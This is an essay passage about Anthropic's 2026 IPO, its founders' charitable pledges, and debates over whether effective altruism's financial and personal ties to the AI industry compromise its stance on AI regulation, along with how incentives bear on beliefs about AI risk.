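On 19 November 2026, Anthropic went public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the value of the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price. Giving that away over 20 years would mean $5.6 billion a year, more than nine times what the critic thought Good Ventures was giving on Open Philanthropy's advice. Many employees have also become rich, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

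Much of this money may go to causes other than AI. Charities that work on global health and animal welfare are hoping for some of it, and Peter Singer called it a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. It is therefore unlikely to finance campaigns for or against a law to halt AI.

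Outside critics worry about the money in effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and fears that billions will flow into the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) says that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's past giving doesn't fit that claim very well, because far more of it has gone to global health than to AI. But past giving may not be a good guide to what newly rich AI researchers will do.

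Williams (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that people who put humanity first should lead instead.

To illustrate the financial part of his argument, suppose a new law would slow AI down and cut Anthropic's value by 20%. The founders' pledges would lose about $22 billion, and every charity hoping for a share would have a reason to hope the law fails, even if nobody threatened it. People also move between the funders and the company. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude, a move he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Even Good Ventures isn't fully independent, since Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round. Rationalists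 have such ties too, since Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to their groups, led that round.

One effective altruist had raised a similar worry about an AI start-up years earlier. If optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, and pessimists can't, this will distort what a community believes even if everyone is honest.

The other part of Williams's argument is weaker. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, he says support for giving an all-powerful AI final control over humanity's future is mainstream among effective altruists. He cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this. Her estimate is a newcomer's impression, and people who expect AI to rule, or would settle for it, don't necessarily want it to. Amodei has rejected the idea, but Williams doubts him because of Amodei's writing and more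 explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

The best answer to Williams is that people with close ties to the industry already support measures that the companies dislike. Open Philanthropy's staff member wanted substantial regulation, and said that organisations Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose. Ties can also bring influence. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, concedes that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. An effective altruist who refused all contact with the industry would have had less chance of improving them.

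This shows that the movement can oppose the companies on particular rules. But Williams's claim was about stopping the companies, which would cost far more. Effective altruists also took those positions before Anthropic's staff had billions to give away. Donors could remove much of the conflict of interest by selling their shares as soon as they can and investing the proceeds outside AI. If they keep the shares, it will be harder to tell whether a charity opposes a halt on the merits.

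Williams's publisher also takes a side in this dispute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Frontiers* ran his article on the day Anthropic went public, one day after the center organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. That isn't a reason to dismiss him, just as owning Anthropic shares doesn't prove that someone is wrong.

### Attacks that treat the movements as one

People outside these arguments rarely distinguish rationalists from effective altruists. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. Forlini reports that the administration was trying to keep AI regulation off the agenda because it feared regulation would cause the US to lose ground to China and hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. The attacks don't seem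 to have worked, since a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and forces everyone else to comply. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. On the left, *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (Johnson, 2026) calls effective altruism a form of philanthropy pushed by rationalists, and says that it puts asteroids and rogue AI ahead of saving poor people's lives. But GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, recommends charities that save lives in poor countries. Such complaints predate the current politics. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) argued that the movement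 was driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

Richard Ngo thinks insiders exaggerate their differences. When Habryka objected to being grouped with Open Philanthropy, Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian telling an atheist he has nothing to do with the Baptists. Ngo said the groups share friends, motives and many policies, and often band together when it matters. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", partly because many of its proposed regulations would let its own members judge which AI systems are acceptable, but added that this didn't make the proposals bad. Habryka accepted that an outsider could sometimes treat the groups as one, but said some of them were trying to get rid of each other. Another reader said the exchange had made them less likely to group Habryka's organization, Lightcone, with the others.

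Grouping rationalists and effective altruists together is reasonable for studying who influences AI policy, but it is a poor guide to what any one member believes. Criticism of effective altruists for getting rich from Anthropic doesn't apply to Soares, who opposes the company, nor does criticism of people who are certain of doom apply to MacAskill.

### What explaining a belief can show

Suppose the arguments alone persuade you that there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the agreement of ten well-informed people raises your estimate to 30%. You then learn that nine of them copied the tenth. Your estimate should fall most of the way back to 10%, but not to zero, because the arguments are as good as they were before. Similarly, learning that selection, deference or money shaped people's opinions about AI can make those opinions weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

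Sceptics' beliefs can be explained in the same way. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. One cause is probably the fear of looking unserious, which Karnofsky had noticed. Money may be another, since many people's salaries and savings now depend on AI continuing to grow. Neither side learns anything about AI by explaining the other's beliefs in this way.

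It helps to compare the views of people with different incentives. If companies spread fear of AI to sell products or win favourable rules, researchers outside those companies should be much less worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of mostly academic AI researchers, 72% of whom wanted safety research to get more priority. This counts against the idea that company money created the worry. It doesn't rule out selection, because researchers who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in its dangers than those who ignore the survey.

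Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested, so his beliefs evidently cost him money. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry and that a network of allies helped orchestrate the publicity. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw inside the companies alarmed him, but it also means that he still had his fears after working at OpenAI and Anthropic.

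Sempere applied the same suspicion to himself. He worried that putting his unease into words might lead him to rationalise it, and that his general distrust of the community's arguments might have made it impossible for any argument to change his mind. As one remedy, he considered making predictions about AI and seeing whose way of thinking did better.
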